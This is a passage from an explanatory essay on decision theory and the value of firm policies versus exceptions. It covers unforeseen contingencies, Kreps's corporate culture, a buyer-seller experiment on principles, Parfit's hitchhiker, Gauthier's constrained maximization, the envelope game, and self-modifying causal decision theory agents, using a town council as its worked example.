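The discovery can reverse the case for refusing or strengthen it, depending on whether refusal would bring about a takeover. On the earlier figures of 1 unit saved and 20 lost, refusal was worth 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37 units before the discovery. After it, the old states contribute nine-tenths of that, or 0.33. If a takeover would happen only after a refusal, and would also leave the council 20 units worse off, the new states contribute 0.1 × −20 = −2, for a total of −1.67. If a takeover would happen however the council treated the group, refusing still saves 1 unit in the new states, and the total rises to 0.43.

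The possibility of surprise therefore counts against an exception only if surprises are more likely to hurt the council after it refuses a hearing than after it grants one. There may well be grounds to expect this, since people whom the council has listened to have less reason to turn some unexpected power against it. But this argument is about people's motives and doesn't follow from the mathematics of growing awareness.

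The 10% in the table is an assumption. The theory fixes the odds among the old states but not how much probability the new ones should get, so it cannot supply a better figure. Karni and Vierø reply, fairly, that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify starting probabilities either, but this is the number the council most needs. When a takeover would follow only refusals, the exception is worth keeping if the new states' probability is below about 1.8% and worth dropping if it is higher.

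The assumption of constant odds is also questionable, because a discovery can show that the agent had misunderstood the old cases as well. For example, the agent might learn that the regional government always steps in before an aggrieved group can take revenge, so revenge was never possible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalized the theory so that a discovery can rule out states the agent had previously thought possible.

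### Expecting surprises that you cannot describe

A council that has been surprised three times could reasonably expect a fourth surprise without any idea what it will be. In *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) model such an agent. The agent assigns a probability to discovering some unknown consequence and a utility to that consequence, even though the agent can't imagine it and it may not exist.

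This would let the council add a line labelled "something we haven't thought of" to its table, even before it had heard of takeovers. Suppose that two of its last fifty refusals led to trouble of a kind nobody had foreseen, and that hearings never did. That suggests a probability of around 4%, and if such trouble tends to do about 20 units of harm, the exception is no longer worth keeping. The estimate is crude, but leaving the line out amounts to an estimate of zero, which is too low given the council's own history.

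If an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms, the theory derives probabilities and utilities from them and describes the agent as maximizing expected utility. The probabilities represent the agent's beliefs about the unknown, but satisfying the axioms doesn't make those beliefs accurate. A nervous council and a complacent one could both satisfy the axioms, even though the nervous one would hear everybody and the complacent one would keep its exception.

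Experience also doesn't always correct a mistaken picture. The governor in the cobra story could see that something had gone wrong. Halpern and colleagues contrast him with an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual every morning in the belief that the sun would not rise without it. The tribe has never missed a day, and the sun has always risen, so its members have never seen anything to make them doubt the ritual. Similarly, a council that hears every group without fail will never find out whether refusing some of them would have been harmless. This is a drawback of broad policies, and it might be worth making an occasional exception in a low-stakes case just to learn what happens.

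### What an earlier self cannot decide

This difficulty is worse for updateless agents, because they try to settle everything in advance. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show the appeal of this approach with a card game that they say is equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

Alice draws a card that is either high or low, with equal chances, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff rewards him for stating his honest belief, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. If she draws a low card and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half every time and she always loses 25 cents.

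The narrow exception in "Never show your card, except when it's low" looks harmless when Alice uses it, but it doubles her average loss. An updateless Alice leaves it out. She can calculate the harm because there are only two cards and she knows both.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that this is also the weakness of updateless choice, which makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. They study agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot model that world completely and has to be able to think of new possibilities as it goes along. Its earlier self therefore did not know enough to make all its decisions for it. Many of the usual mathematical guarantees for Bayesian learning also no longer apply, because they assume that the truth was among the agent's hypotheses from the start. Without that assumption,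 an agent's beliefs can swing back and forth forever.

When a new possibility appears, an agent can ask what its earlier self would have chosen had it known. This question often has no definite answer, because the earlier self had no probability for the new possibility. Reverse Bayesianism supplies only part of an answer, by preserving the earlier self's odds among the old possibilities. Two people could therefore sincerely try to honour the same old commitment and disagree about what it requires, and each might suspect the other of cheating.

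### The trust game and the name for sale

The economist David Kreps took up that problem in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990). Kreps first presented the paper at a conference in Japan in 1984, according to Itoh's *A Retrospective* (2016). He wanted to explain what a firm's culture is for and began with a simple game about trust.

A buyer decides whether to trust a seller. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does, the seller can honour her trust, in which case both get 1, or abuse it, in which case he gets 2 and she loses 1. (These payoffs come from an online summary of the paper, *Kreps (1990)* (2016).) If they play only once, the seller will abuse her trust. The buyer expects this and won't trust him, so both get 0 when they could have had 1.

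Repetition can solve the problem. Suppose the buyer trusts the seller until he abuses her trust, then never trusts him again, and the seller values a payoff in the next round at β times the same payoff now. Honouring her trust forever is worth 1 + β + β² + …, which equals 1/(1 − β), while abusing it is worth 2 now and nothing later. So the seller does at least as well by honouring her trust if β is at least one half. He honours it at β = 0.6, where doing so is worth 2.5, but abuses it at β = 0.4, where honouring it is worth only about 1.67.

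A seller who is in business for just one round has no later rounds to protect, so he ought to cheat. Kreps's solution was to attach the reputation to a name that can outlast its owners. Each seller buys the name from the previous one and sells it to the next. Customers trust any seller whose name has never been linked to an abuse, and nobody will pay for a name that has been.

Suppose the name costs 3. A seller who honours his customer's trust pays 3, earns 1 and sells the name for 3, so he gains 1 overall. If he abuses her trust, he pays 3, earns 2 and has nothing left to sell, so he loses 1. At any price p, honouring trust nets 1 and abusing it nets 2 − p, so the seller does better by honouring it whenever p is above 1. This is true even if he doesn't care what happens after he retires, because he cares what his successor will pay for the name.

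The arrangement is fragile because the name has value only if people expect later buyers to trust it. If everybody expected the opposite, the name would be worthless, sellers would have no reason to behave, and that expectation would also prove correct. According to the online summary, the trusting outcome is the most fragile of the possible ones, and a name in this model does not become more valuable as its honourable record gets longer. Many institutions also have no market for their names. Councillors can't sell the council's good name when they leave office, so they need some other reason to care about it.

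### Why a principle that fits badly can still pay

In the trust game, everyone can tell honour from abuse. In most real relationships they often can't, and this is why unforeseen contingencies matter to Kreps. Itoh's summary of the argument concerns an employer and an employee:

1. The two cannot list everything that might happen, so their contract leaves a great deal open. One of them, usually the employer, gets the authority to decide what to do as events arise.
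2. The employee will accept this only if she trusts the employer to use the authority fairly.
3. The employer has a reason to be fair if unfairness would damage a valuable reputation.
4. It will damage the reputation only if people can tell, after the event, whether the employer acted fairly. When nobody foresaw the event, they have no agreed standard to judge by.
5. A principle that everyone knows and expects the employer to follow can provide the standard, even for events that nobody had in mind when they adopted it.

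The principle works as a focal point, a solution that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Kreps defined corporate culture as partly the principle and partly the means by which a firm communicates it. Subordinates have to understand the principle to monitor it, and their superiors have to understand it to apply it faithfully. In *The Economic Efficiency of Corporate Culture*, Camerer and Vepsalainen (1988) likewise describe culture as a set of broad, tacitly understood rules for "a wide variety of unimaginable circumstances".

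Kreps concluded that a firm may do well to follow its principle even where it fits badly. Suppose a firm is known for never laying off staff in a downturn. One year a department has no work at all, and keeping its staff will cost 2 units more than letting them go. The firm's reputation is worth 3 units. People outside the department can't see whether it is really idle, and there is an 80% chance that they would see the layoffs as a betrayal and stop trusting the firm. Making an exception would save 2 units but have an expected cost of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the firm should keep the staff even though its managers are right that the principle doesn't suit the case.

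If the firm can prove that the department is idle, the chance of a misunderstanding might drop to 10%. The expected loss would then fall to 0.3, and the firm should make the exception. This calculation depends on whether the people whose trust the firm needs can check that the case is special, not on how confident the firm is.

This argument supports breadth, firmness and a lack of detail. Employees can easily monitor a principle that covers everything and has no exceptions. They would struggle to monitor one with forty exceptions, because in any new situation they would have to work out whether any of them applied. If a firm will depart from its principle whenever that seems best, employees have nothing to monitor.

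Kreps acknowledged that the account would not be complete until economists had a framework for dealing with the unforeseen. Itoh reports that Kreps later built a formal model in which a person's preference for keeping options open reveals that they expect unforeseen contingencies. Itoh also reports that Steven Tadelis formally analyzed the trade in names in 1999.

The fifth step still has a gap. "Treat staff fairly" covers every situation that could arise, but two honest people may disagree about what it requires in most of them. A principle can protect a reputation only if people interpret it in roughly the same way when something new happens, and theory cannot establish that they will.

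### Rules and principles in the laboratory

In *Building an Equilibrium* (2021, published in *Organization Science* in 2023), Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues tested whether broad agreements help people cope with a change they could not foresee. The 242 participants, drawn from a university subject pool, formed 121 buyer-seller pairs. They traded anonymously by computer and kept the same partner throughout.

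In each round, the seller chose a quality from 0 to 10 and the buyer, at the same time, chose a price from 0 to 100. The product was worth ten times its quality to the buyer, and the highest quality cost the seller 40 points. Together they earned the most at quality 10, which left 60 points to share. A price of 70 gave each 30 points. The seller could cheat by delivering a low-quality product, and the buyer could cheat by paying nothing.

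Everyone knew that the game would change after five rounds, but not how. Before the first round, each pair had 15 minutes to chat and write a non-binding joint statement about how they would play the *whole* game. Three research assistants later read the chats and statements, and recorded a rule if the pair had agreed on a specific quality and price, and a principle if it had agreed on general guidelines that did not depend on those numbers. For example, "Quality 10 for 70 points" would be a rule, while "Always deliver the best quality and split the profit equally" would be a principle.

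After the fifth round the product became twice as valuable to the buyer, so the old price of 70 no longer split the profit equally. In about a third of rounds she could now also buy the highest quality elsewhere for 40 points, leaving the seller with his costs and no income. The game had a 10% chance of ending after each round. The researchers had drawn the length in advance, and it was 12 rounds for everyone.

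In the baseline condition, where the pairs received no further advice, 18 of the 60 pairs (30%) stated a principle. All 18 also stated a rule, which served as an example of how to apply the principle to the first five rounds. Another 41 pairs stated only a rule, and one pair stated neither. Before the change, the pairs with principles and the pairs with only rules earned about the same. After it, the pairs with principles averaged 1,752 points, which was 91% of the 1,920-point maximum for perfect cooperation. The pairs with only rules averaged 1,348 points, or 70%. The gap remained when Gibbons and colleagues compared only the pairs that had cooperated perfectly before the change.

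They also looked at how the principles might have helped. Before the change, they showed each participant three ways the game might develop and asked what the agreement required in each and what the participant would actually do. Participants were bound by their second answer if that version came up. If Kreps's account is right, pairs with principles should agree more often about what their agreement required. They did so somewhat more often, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.24, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up 24% of the time if there were no real difference). The difference was clearer on a measure of whether *both* partners did what they themselves thought the agreement required, where pairs with principles scored 92% higher. The principles seem to have helped more by increasing good faith than by improving understanding.

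### Did the principles cause the higher earnings?

The baseline comparison can't settle this, because nobody assigned the principles at random. Pairs who trusted each other more, or thought harder about the future, may have been more likely both to state a principle and to cooperate after the change.

Gibbons and colleagues therefore added a nudge to the instructions for the other 61 pairs, reminding them that they did not yet know what the second part would be like and suggesting that they think about the principles they would like to act on. The nudge had a large effect on what people wrote, with 52 of the 61 pairs (85%) stating a principle, but almost no effect on what they earned.

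| Outcome | Change with the nudge | p |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs settled on the highest quality in the three scenarios | more often | 0.03 |
| Sellers did what they thought the agreement required | more often | 0.03 |
| Buyers did what they thought the agreement required | slightly more often | 0.21 |
| Buyers paid at least what sellers expected | slightly less often | 0.47 |
| Joint earnings after the change | slightly higher | 0.77 |

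The trouble came from the price. In 39 of the nudged pairs, the seller was ready to start the second part at quality 10. In 21 of these pairs, the buyer paid at least what the seller expected, and quality averaged 9.4 over the remaining rounds. In the other 18, the buyer paid less than the seller expected, and quality gradually fell, averaging 6.6. Both partners gain from a larger profit, so they had little reason to argue about quality. The price determined how they split that profit, and no price was obviously correct once the value of the product had changed.

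If stating a principle by itself accounted for the whole baseline gap of 404 points, then raising the share of pairs with principles by 55 percentage points should have raised average earnings by about 220 points. Gibbons and colleagues calculate that 30 pairs would have been enough to detect a rise of 404 points. By the same calculation, about 100 pairs would be enough to detect a rise of 220, and the study had 121. The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence that getting people to write down a principle does not, on its own, produce the benefit the baseline gap suggested.

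It is weaker evidence about principles that people arrive at themselves. Gibbons and colleagues suspect that many of the nudged pairs' principles were poor ones. Nudged pairs with principles earned less than baseline pairs with principles and were less likely to report that their agreement was clearly worded. They were also somewhat more likely to report that the partners had read it differently, and pairs that reported this earned much less. Promises came up in 18% of the baseline pairs with principles but in 5% of the nudged ones. Some baseline pairs may also have understood a principle without stating it, in which case the nudge merely got others like them to write down what they already understood.

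This evidence is equally consistent with good principles causing good results and with trusting, careful partners causing both. Gibbons and colleagues argue that the second explanation can't fully account for the evidence, because the nudge improved sellers' conduct. They are probably right, but the better conduct did not lead to higher earnings.

The experiment also leaves out much of what Kreps had in mind. Each pair played alone, with no later partners to impress and no name to sell, so a broken agreement could damage only that one relationship. And the participants knew that a change was coming, even though they couldn't describe it, which is easier than not expecting one.

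The quarrels over price still show what a broad policy can leave unsettled. "Deliver the best quality" easily applied to the new situation because it was clear and both partners wanted it. But they also needed to agree on how to divide the profit, which was harder to do in advance. The council's policy of hearing every affected group has a similar gap. It makes clear who gets a hearing, even for kinds of group that nobody has imagined, but not how much weight the council will give to what they say, so any dispute with a new group will probably be about that.

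## Why might new partners avoid an agent that looks for exceptions?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver nearby stops, and he promises her a large reward if she will take him home. But he never does anything that would be worse for himself, and he can't lie convincingly. Once he is home, paying her would be worse for him, so he knows he won't do it. The driver can tell that he won't pay, and she leaves him in the desert.

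This problem, now known as Parfit's hitchhiker, involves an ordinary exception: "keep your promises, except when you already have what you wanted". The exception would save the traveller from paying the reward once he got home, but the driver expects him to use it and so won't take him.

Being someone who pays can benefit the traveller even if the driver sometimes misjudges character. Suppose the ride is worth 1,000 units to the traveller, the reward is 100, and the driver judges correctly with probability x whether he will pay. A traveller who would pay gets the ride with probability x and keeps 900. One who wouldn't pay gets it with probability 1 − x and keeps 1,000. Being someone who pays is better on average if x is above 1,000/1,900, or about 53%, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin. If the reward is 900, x has to be above about 91%.

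### Constrained maximization

David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this kind of reasoning in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer does whatever best serves her own interests, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximizer joins fair arrangements that benefit everyone involved and sticks to them even when cheating would benefit her more, provided she expects the others to do the same. She acts like a straightforward maximizer with everyone else. This exception to her policy depends on whether the other party will reciprocate, not on whether he can hurt her.

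In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a lone defector gets 3 points and the player he exploits gets 0. If everyone could read each other's dispositions, constrained maximizers would cooperate with each other and earn 2 each, while straightforward maximizers would always end up in mutual defection and earn 1. If nobody could read anybody, straightforward maximizers would do better. Gauthier thinks people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

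Let k be the share of constrained maximizers in the population and m the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate. Let e be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for a fellow cooperator while he recognizes her and exploits her. All other meetings end in mutual defection. The average scores are

constrained: 1 + k × m − (1 − k) × e

straightforward: 1 + 2 × k × e

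and constrained maximization does better if m/e > 1 + 1/k. Gauthier states the condition for any payoffs, and this is what it comes to with these ones. In the table, m is 0.6 throughout.

| Share of constrained maximizers (k) | m/e must exceed | Scores if e = 0.1 (m/e = 6) | Scores if e = 0.24 (m/e = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | constrained 0.97, straightforward 1.02 | constrained 0.84, straightforward 1.05 |
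| 50% | 3 | constrained 1.25, straightforward 1.10 | constrained 1.18, straightforward 1.24 |
| 90% | 2.1 | constrained 1.53, straightforward 1.18 | constrained 1.52, straightforward 1.43 |

A constrained maximizer surrounded by cheats has few people to cooperate with and many who will exploit her, so she needs to be a very good judge of character. If everyone independently reads everyone else correctly with the same probability x, then m is x², e is x(1 − x), and m/e is x/(1 − x). x has to be above three-quarters if half the population is constrained, and above two-thirds even if nearly everyone is.

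It is doubtful that people can read each other that well. *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* reports that raters took three or four seconds to form an impression of a stranger playing a prisoner's dilemma and were right more often than not about what the stranger would do. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* reached the conclusion in its title. Beating chance is also not enough, because with 60% accuracy the ratio is only 1.5 and constrained maximization loses in every population. Gauthier rightly argued that constrained maximizers have good reason to get better at spotting cheats, but cheats also have good reason to get better at hiding.

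Peter Danielson pointed out another weakness in *Artificial Morality* (1992). A constrained maximizer cooperates even with people who would cooperate whatever she did, although she would lose nothing by cheating them. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperator" cheats these people, getting a payoff of 3 instead of 2, and cooperates only with those whose cooperation depends on its own. A partner who can read this disposition has no reason to avoid the agent if his own cooperation is conditional. Gauthier's argument therefore supports treating people fairly when they would withdraw if they expected mistreatment, but it doesn't by itself rule out an exception for those who can't or won't withdraw.

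### The envelope game

A partner who can't read an agent's disposition may still notice how it makes decisions. If you ask a colleague to proofread a paper and she asks how many pages it has, you learn something about her even if she then agrees. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, use this example to introduce a game with two players and repeated rounds:

1. Chance puts a note in an envelope saying whether player 1's temptation to defect is low or high this time.
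2. Player 1 decides whether to open the envelope.
3. Player 1 cooperates or defects.
4. Player 2, who has seen both of these choices, continues the relationship or ends it. If he continues, there is another round with probability w.

Suppose cooperation earns each player 1 unit per round. If player 1 defects, player 2 loses 5, and player 1 gets 2 when the temptation is low (80% of the time) or 12 when it is high. With w at 0.8, if neither player breaks off the relationship, it lasts five rounds on average and is worth 5 units to each of them.

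Player 2 would like a partner who always cooperates. A partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low gives him an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 units per round, so he is better off without her. If player 1 looks and sees a temptation of 12, she will take it, because the whole relationship is worth only 5 to her, so her promise to look and cooperate anyway isn't credible.

Now suppose that player 2 ends the relationship whenever player 1 looks. If she defects without looking, she gets 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 units on average and loses the relationship. If she opens the envelope, he will leave because she looked, so she may as well defect whatever she finds, which also earns her 4 on average. Both options give her less than 5, so she cooperates without looking.

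In symbols, let a be player 1's payoff from a round of cooperation, p the probability of a low temptation, and c_low and c_high the payoffs from defecting. Cooperating without looking is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, while cooperating after looking is not, if

p × c_low + (1 − p) × c_high ≤ a/(1 − w) < c_high.

The left side is the average temptation, the middle is the value of the relationship, and the right side is the largest temptation. An agent that looks has to resist the largest temptation, but one that doesn't look only has to resist the average one.

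| High temptation | Average temptation | Cooperating after looking | Cooperating without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | stable | stable |
| 12 | 4 | not stable | stable |
| 20 | 5.6 | not stable | not stable |

Looking in the envelope is like checking whether an exception applies. Looking has no direct effect on payoffs, but Good's theorem doesn't apply because player 2 reacts to the looking itself.

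Hoffman and colleagues argue that if there is even a small chance that player 1 will look, player 2 does better by taking into account whether he does, even if that means ending a profitable relationship over a look that has done player 2 no harm. They also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, with 10,000 runs for each of 50 values of a, each starting from a random mixture of strategies. Some populations settled on cooperation without looking. Others ended up with player 1 always defecting and player 2 nearly always leaving, which is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. So an agent that stops looking for exceptions can't count on finding partners who will reward it.

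### When partners put up with exceptions

Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, analyse a version of the game in which the players meet only once. Player 2 sees whether player 1 has looked at the temptation, and can then leave, in which case both get 0, or stay and let player 1 choose. Unlike in the repeated game, low temptations are not worth taking.

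Suppose cooperation earns each player 1 unit. Defecting earns player 1 nothing when the temptation is low and 3 when it is high, and a defection under high temptation costs player 2 9 units. What happens depends on how often the temptation is low:

- Below 67% of the time, player 2 leaves, because even a player 1 who hadn't looked would expect to gain by defecting.
- Between 67% and 90%, player 1 cooperates without looking, because player 2 would leave if she looked.
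- From 90% upwards, player 1 looks and defects when it pays, and player 2 stays anyway. At 95%, for example, he still gains 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 units on average.

If player 2 loses only 1 unit from a defection under high temptation, he tolerates looking whenever the temptation is low at least half the time, and the middle range disappears. A partner will therefore put up with an agent that makes exceptions if they are rare enough or do him little enough harm. Hilbe and colleagues find that cooperating without looking matters most when the agent is most tempted to defect on the occasions when defecting would hurt its partner most.

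### What happens in the laboratory

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that tested these ideas with economic games. In one, participants could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them before deciding. The other measured calculation by how long participants spent considering the cost. In both experiments, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they made the decision. Observers judged uncalculating cooperators to be more trustworthy than calculating ones, and the uncalculating cooperators did prove more trustworthy.

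These experiments support the main assumption of the envelope game, that partners care whether someone looks and have reason to. But participants decided for themselves whether to calculate, so their choices may only have revealed who was already trustworthy. The experiments therefore don't show that a calculating person would become more trustworthy by not looking.

Hoffman and colleagues also point to research suggesting that people cooperate more when they decide quickly. That finding has not held up well. In one well-known experiment, time pressure raised contributions by 8.6 percentage points, but 21 preregistered replications found a combined difference of −0.37 points. About two-thirds of the participants under time pressure missed the deadline, which makes the result harder to interpret. The envelope game still applies if quick decisions are no more generous, as long as partners notice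 calculation and distrust it.

### Is it enough to seem principled?

If partners reward people who look principled, a straightforward maximizer can imitate them and cheat when cheating benefits it. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected* describes this as a problem for any signal that cooperators use to find each other. It discusses the Frank-Hirshleifer model, in which emotions such as sympathy and gratitude make people generous and show in their behaviour in ways that are hard to fake.

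According to *Cooperating to show that you care*, a signal stays honest if sending it is worthwhile for honest signallers but not for dishonest ones. For example, a hungry chick gains more from food than a full one, so begging can be worthwhile only for the hungry chick. Leaving the envelope shut works similarly. An agent that intends to cooperate in any case loses nothing by not looking, while an agent that is waiting for a big temptation loses the chance to recognize it.

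In the repeated game with a high temptation of 12, player 1 could secretly look in every round, cooperate when the temptation is low and take the 12 when it comes. If player 2 never catches her looking, she earns 3.2/(1 − 0.64), or about 8.9 units, compared with 5 for honest cooperation. If he catches each look with probability z and then ends the relationship, she earns 3.2/(1 − 0.64 × (1 − z)), which falls to 5 when z is about 44%. He can therefore make peeking unprofitable by catching slightly less than half of her looks.

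People do give themselves away to some extent. Hoffman and colleagues note that deliberating slows reactions, enlarges the pupils and raises the heart rate, and that it sometimes makes people blush or stammer. A partner in the next room would notice none of this, and someone who deliberates alone the night before shows no sign of it by morning. The objection is therefore a good one against a person who can calculate in private. It is weaker against a town council, which has to write its exceptions down and instruct its clerks to apply them. (Computer programs that can read each other's code are an extreme case of the same kind.)

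### Can a rational policy require an irrational act?

Suppose the traveller has changed and now keeps his promises, so the driver takes him home. The traveller is standing at his front door with the money in his hand, and nothing he does now can put him back in the desert. Is it rational for him to pay?

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier argues that it is rational for the traveller to pay. He holds that a choice is rational if it expresses a rational disposition, and that a disposition is rational if having it serves the agent at least as well as any alternative. The traveller's disposition to keep promises meets this test because it got the traveller home.

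Parfit disagrees. He imagines a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that a robber's threats won't influence him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. Parfit would therefore say that the traveller had good reason to become someone who pays, but that paying might still be irrational. Causal decision theorists say much the same about taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

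Parfit's example shows that a useful disposition doesn't automatically make the acts it produces rational. Gauthier had also applied his principle to nuclear deterrence, where it implied that if making a threat was rational, carrying it out could be rational even after it had failed to deter. He later gave this up and proposed a narrower test in "Assure and Threaten" (1994), that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The traveller should pay, since being home and 100 units poorer is better than being in the desert. A government whose threat has failed should not carry it out, because it would have been better off never making the threat.

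Unlike updateless choice, this test would rule out paying in counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed heads, because an agent that pays at that point ends up poorer than if it had never had a policy of paying. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based version of causal decision theory that also ignores certain observations. He admits this is counterintuitive but argues that it becomes a virtue when an agent needs to give reliable assurances.

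The driver only needs to know whether the traveller will pay, so she doesn't have to settle any of this. But if he believes that paying will be irrational and always does what he believes to be rational, she should leave him where he is. A traveller who agrees with Parfit needs something else to make him pay, such as a strong habit, an enforceable contract, or a watch left as a deposit. Any of these would satisfy the driver, and a deposit worth more than the reward would be enough even if she couldn't judge his intentions at all.

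### When strangers judge by the record

The driver can watch the traveller's face, but most future partners aren't there when an agent makes its decisions. They learn later what it did, and perhaps what excuse it gave. In *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, Bracht and Feltovich compared two kinds of evidence in a trust game. Investors received a message from the person they might trust, saw that person's previous decision, or both. The previous decision influenced investors more than the message did.

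Actions can be ambiguous, though. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, model a group whose members first decide whether to contribute to a common project. Some face genuine hardship, such as illness, and contributing would harm them more than it would help everyone else. A member who just doesn't want to contribute can also claim hardship and will sometimes get away with it. Strangers then see each member's record and decide whom to trust. Unlike impatient members, patient ones honor that trust because they want future strangers to trust them too.

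The group can have a flexible rule, "contribute, except in hardship", or a rigid one without the exception. The flexible rule survives only if trusting people who seem to have a good excuse is worthwhile on average. In Lie-Panis and colleagues' illustration, a person who trusts someone gives up 1 unit and gets back 2 if the trust is repaid, so at least half of the people with apparent excuses have to be reliable. Suppose 600 of 1,000 members repay trust, and 200 members, who are as reliable as the rest on average, face hardship. The shares in this table are invented, and more people shirk in the second column because excuses are easier to fake.

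| | 20% of false excuses succeed | 40% of false excuses succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Members with real hardship | 200 | 200 |
| Members who shirk without hardship | 160 | 240 |
| Shirkers who pass as hardship cases | 32 | 96 |
| Reliable members among all those with apparent excuses | 120 of 232 (52%) | 120 of 296 (41%) |

In the second column, strangers should stop accepting excuses, and the flexible rule collapses. The rigid rule can still work. If only 15% of members who are not in hardship would shirk under it, and 40% of those in hardship would contribute, there are 760 contributors. Of these, 560 (74%) are reliable, so strangers can safely trust anyone who contributed. But 80 people in hardship each give up 2 units to produce a benefit of 0.75, and 40 reliable people who were too hard-pressed to contribute lose the strangers' trust.

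Lie-Panis and colleagues conclude that flexible rules are more efficient where they work, but that rigid rules work in more situations. They expect to find flexible rules among family and friends, or where hardship is easy to verify, and rigid ones among strangers. For example, they note that people make allowances for women much more often in late pregnancy than in early pregnancy, when the need is similar but less visible. Their conclusions are predictions rather than findings, because they collected no new data and in their model the ambiguous situation arises only once per person.

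Kreps's employer with an idle department had the same difficulty in showing outsiders that an exception was justified. An honest agent's exception also becomes less credible when other people abuse similar exceptions, so the agent may lose a partner even when its excuse is excellent.

The wording of the town council's exception therefore matters as much as its accuracy. An outsider can easily check "We hear every group except those whose members have all left the town." If the council instead says "We hear every group except those we judge to be harmless," an outsider can't tell whether it judged carefully or chose the answer that suited it.

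We can add the loss from discouraging partners to the earlier figures. If the chance of a reversal is 1%, refusing a powerless group gains the council 0.79 units on average. Suppose a charity considering a joint project worth 5 units to the council reads about the refusal in the minutes. If this makes the charity more likely to walk away by more than 16 percentage points, the exception leaves the council worse off on average. If ten such partners will read the minutes over the years, an increase of 1.6 points for each is enough. The council doesn't know who these partners will be, so it can't hide the refusal from them or explain it to each of them in advance.

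One experiment that Hoffman and colleagues cite suggests that the charity might care how the council treats somebody else. Participants cooperated more with people who had helped a third party while believing that nobody would be able to return the favour. Such help is informative because the helper had no obvious strategic reason to give it. The council's refusal of another group is less informative if the charity has good lawyers and many voters among its members, since the council has never been tempted to ignore groups like that. The charity should worry mainly if it might one day be as weak as the group the council refused.

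## What happens to exceptions when successors take over?

An exception can outlast the people who wrote it. If a council's standing orders include a clause that lists groups for clerks to ignore, the clause stays there until someone removes it, even after the councillors who wrote it retire. Later councillors may apply it without knowing its purpose, or wish their predecessors had not written it.

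The easiest successor to analyse is a program that the agent writes itself, because the agent then decides exactly which exceptions to pass on.

### The exception a CDT agent passes on

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent takes both boxes, so the predictor usually leaves out the $1 million. Suppose the agent can rewrite its own code at seven o'clock, before it chooses. Decision theorists call the program it writes Son-of-CDT.

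If the predictor will read the new program at eight o'clock, the rewriting affects whether the predictor puts the million dollars in the box. A successor that takes one box can expect $979,000 more than a successor that takes both, so the causal decision theory (CDT) agent writes a successor that takes one box.

Suppose instead that the predictor read the old program at six o'clock, worked out what successor it would write at seven, and filled the boxes accordingly. Nothing the agent does at seven can change their contents. If the agent thinks the million is there with probability q, it expects a one-boxing successor to get q × $1,000,000 and a two-boxing successor to get $1,000 more. The agent therefore writes a two-boxing successor, as the predictor foresaw.

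| What the predictor read | What Son-of-CDT does | Its expected winnings | Expected winnings of a successor that always takes one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new program | takes one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| The old program | takes both boxes | $11,000 | $990,000 |

Son-of-CDT therefore takes one box, except when the prediction did not depend on the rewriting. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, adds that any programs Son-of-CDT writes will keep the same exception, as will the programs they write. A distant descendant will still take both boxes if the predictor worked from the original code, even if the prediction is recent.

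Timing has the same effect in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that can rewrite itself before and after someone copies it. Before the copying, it will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 points instead of 1. Its goals are the same after the copying, but it will no longer make this change, because it regards the copy's choice as independent of its own.

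Someone with an old copy of the code can exploit this. Soares and Fallenstein's *retro-blackmail* problem is a variant of their story about the trading program and the virus. The blackmailer still releases the virus only if he is confident of being paid, but this time he has the program's original code. The program has this information and can rewrite itself before he decides.

The agent would do best to commit itself to refusing to pay. The blackmailer could work out from its original code that it would make this commitment, and would leave the virus alone. But a CDT agent reasons that the blackmailer is studying its old code, which it can't change by rewriting itself now. If he is going to release the virus, paying will lose the agent $100 million and refusing will lose it $150 million, so a commitment to refuse can only make things worse. The agent therefore doesn't make the commitment,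 and the blackmailer collects the money. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent certain of being blackmailed would even pay $49 million to prevent anyone from installing the commitment, since its total loss, including the $100 million payment, would be $149 million, which is still less than $150 million.

An updateless version of causal decision theory (CDT) also pays the blackmailer, because its policy has no causal effect on the old copy either. Soares and Fallenstein think an agent should treat its choice as determining what every instance of its algorithm does, including the one the blackmailer is studying. They concede that nobody has a fully satisfactory formal account of this.

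### Would a CDT agent really write the exception?

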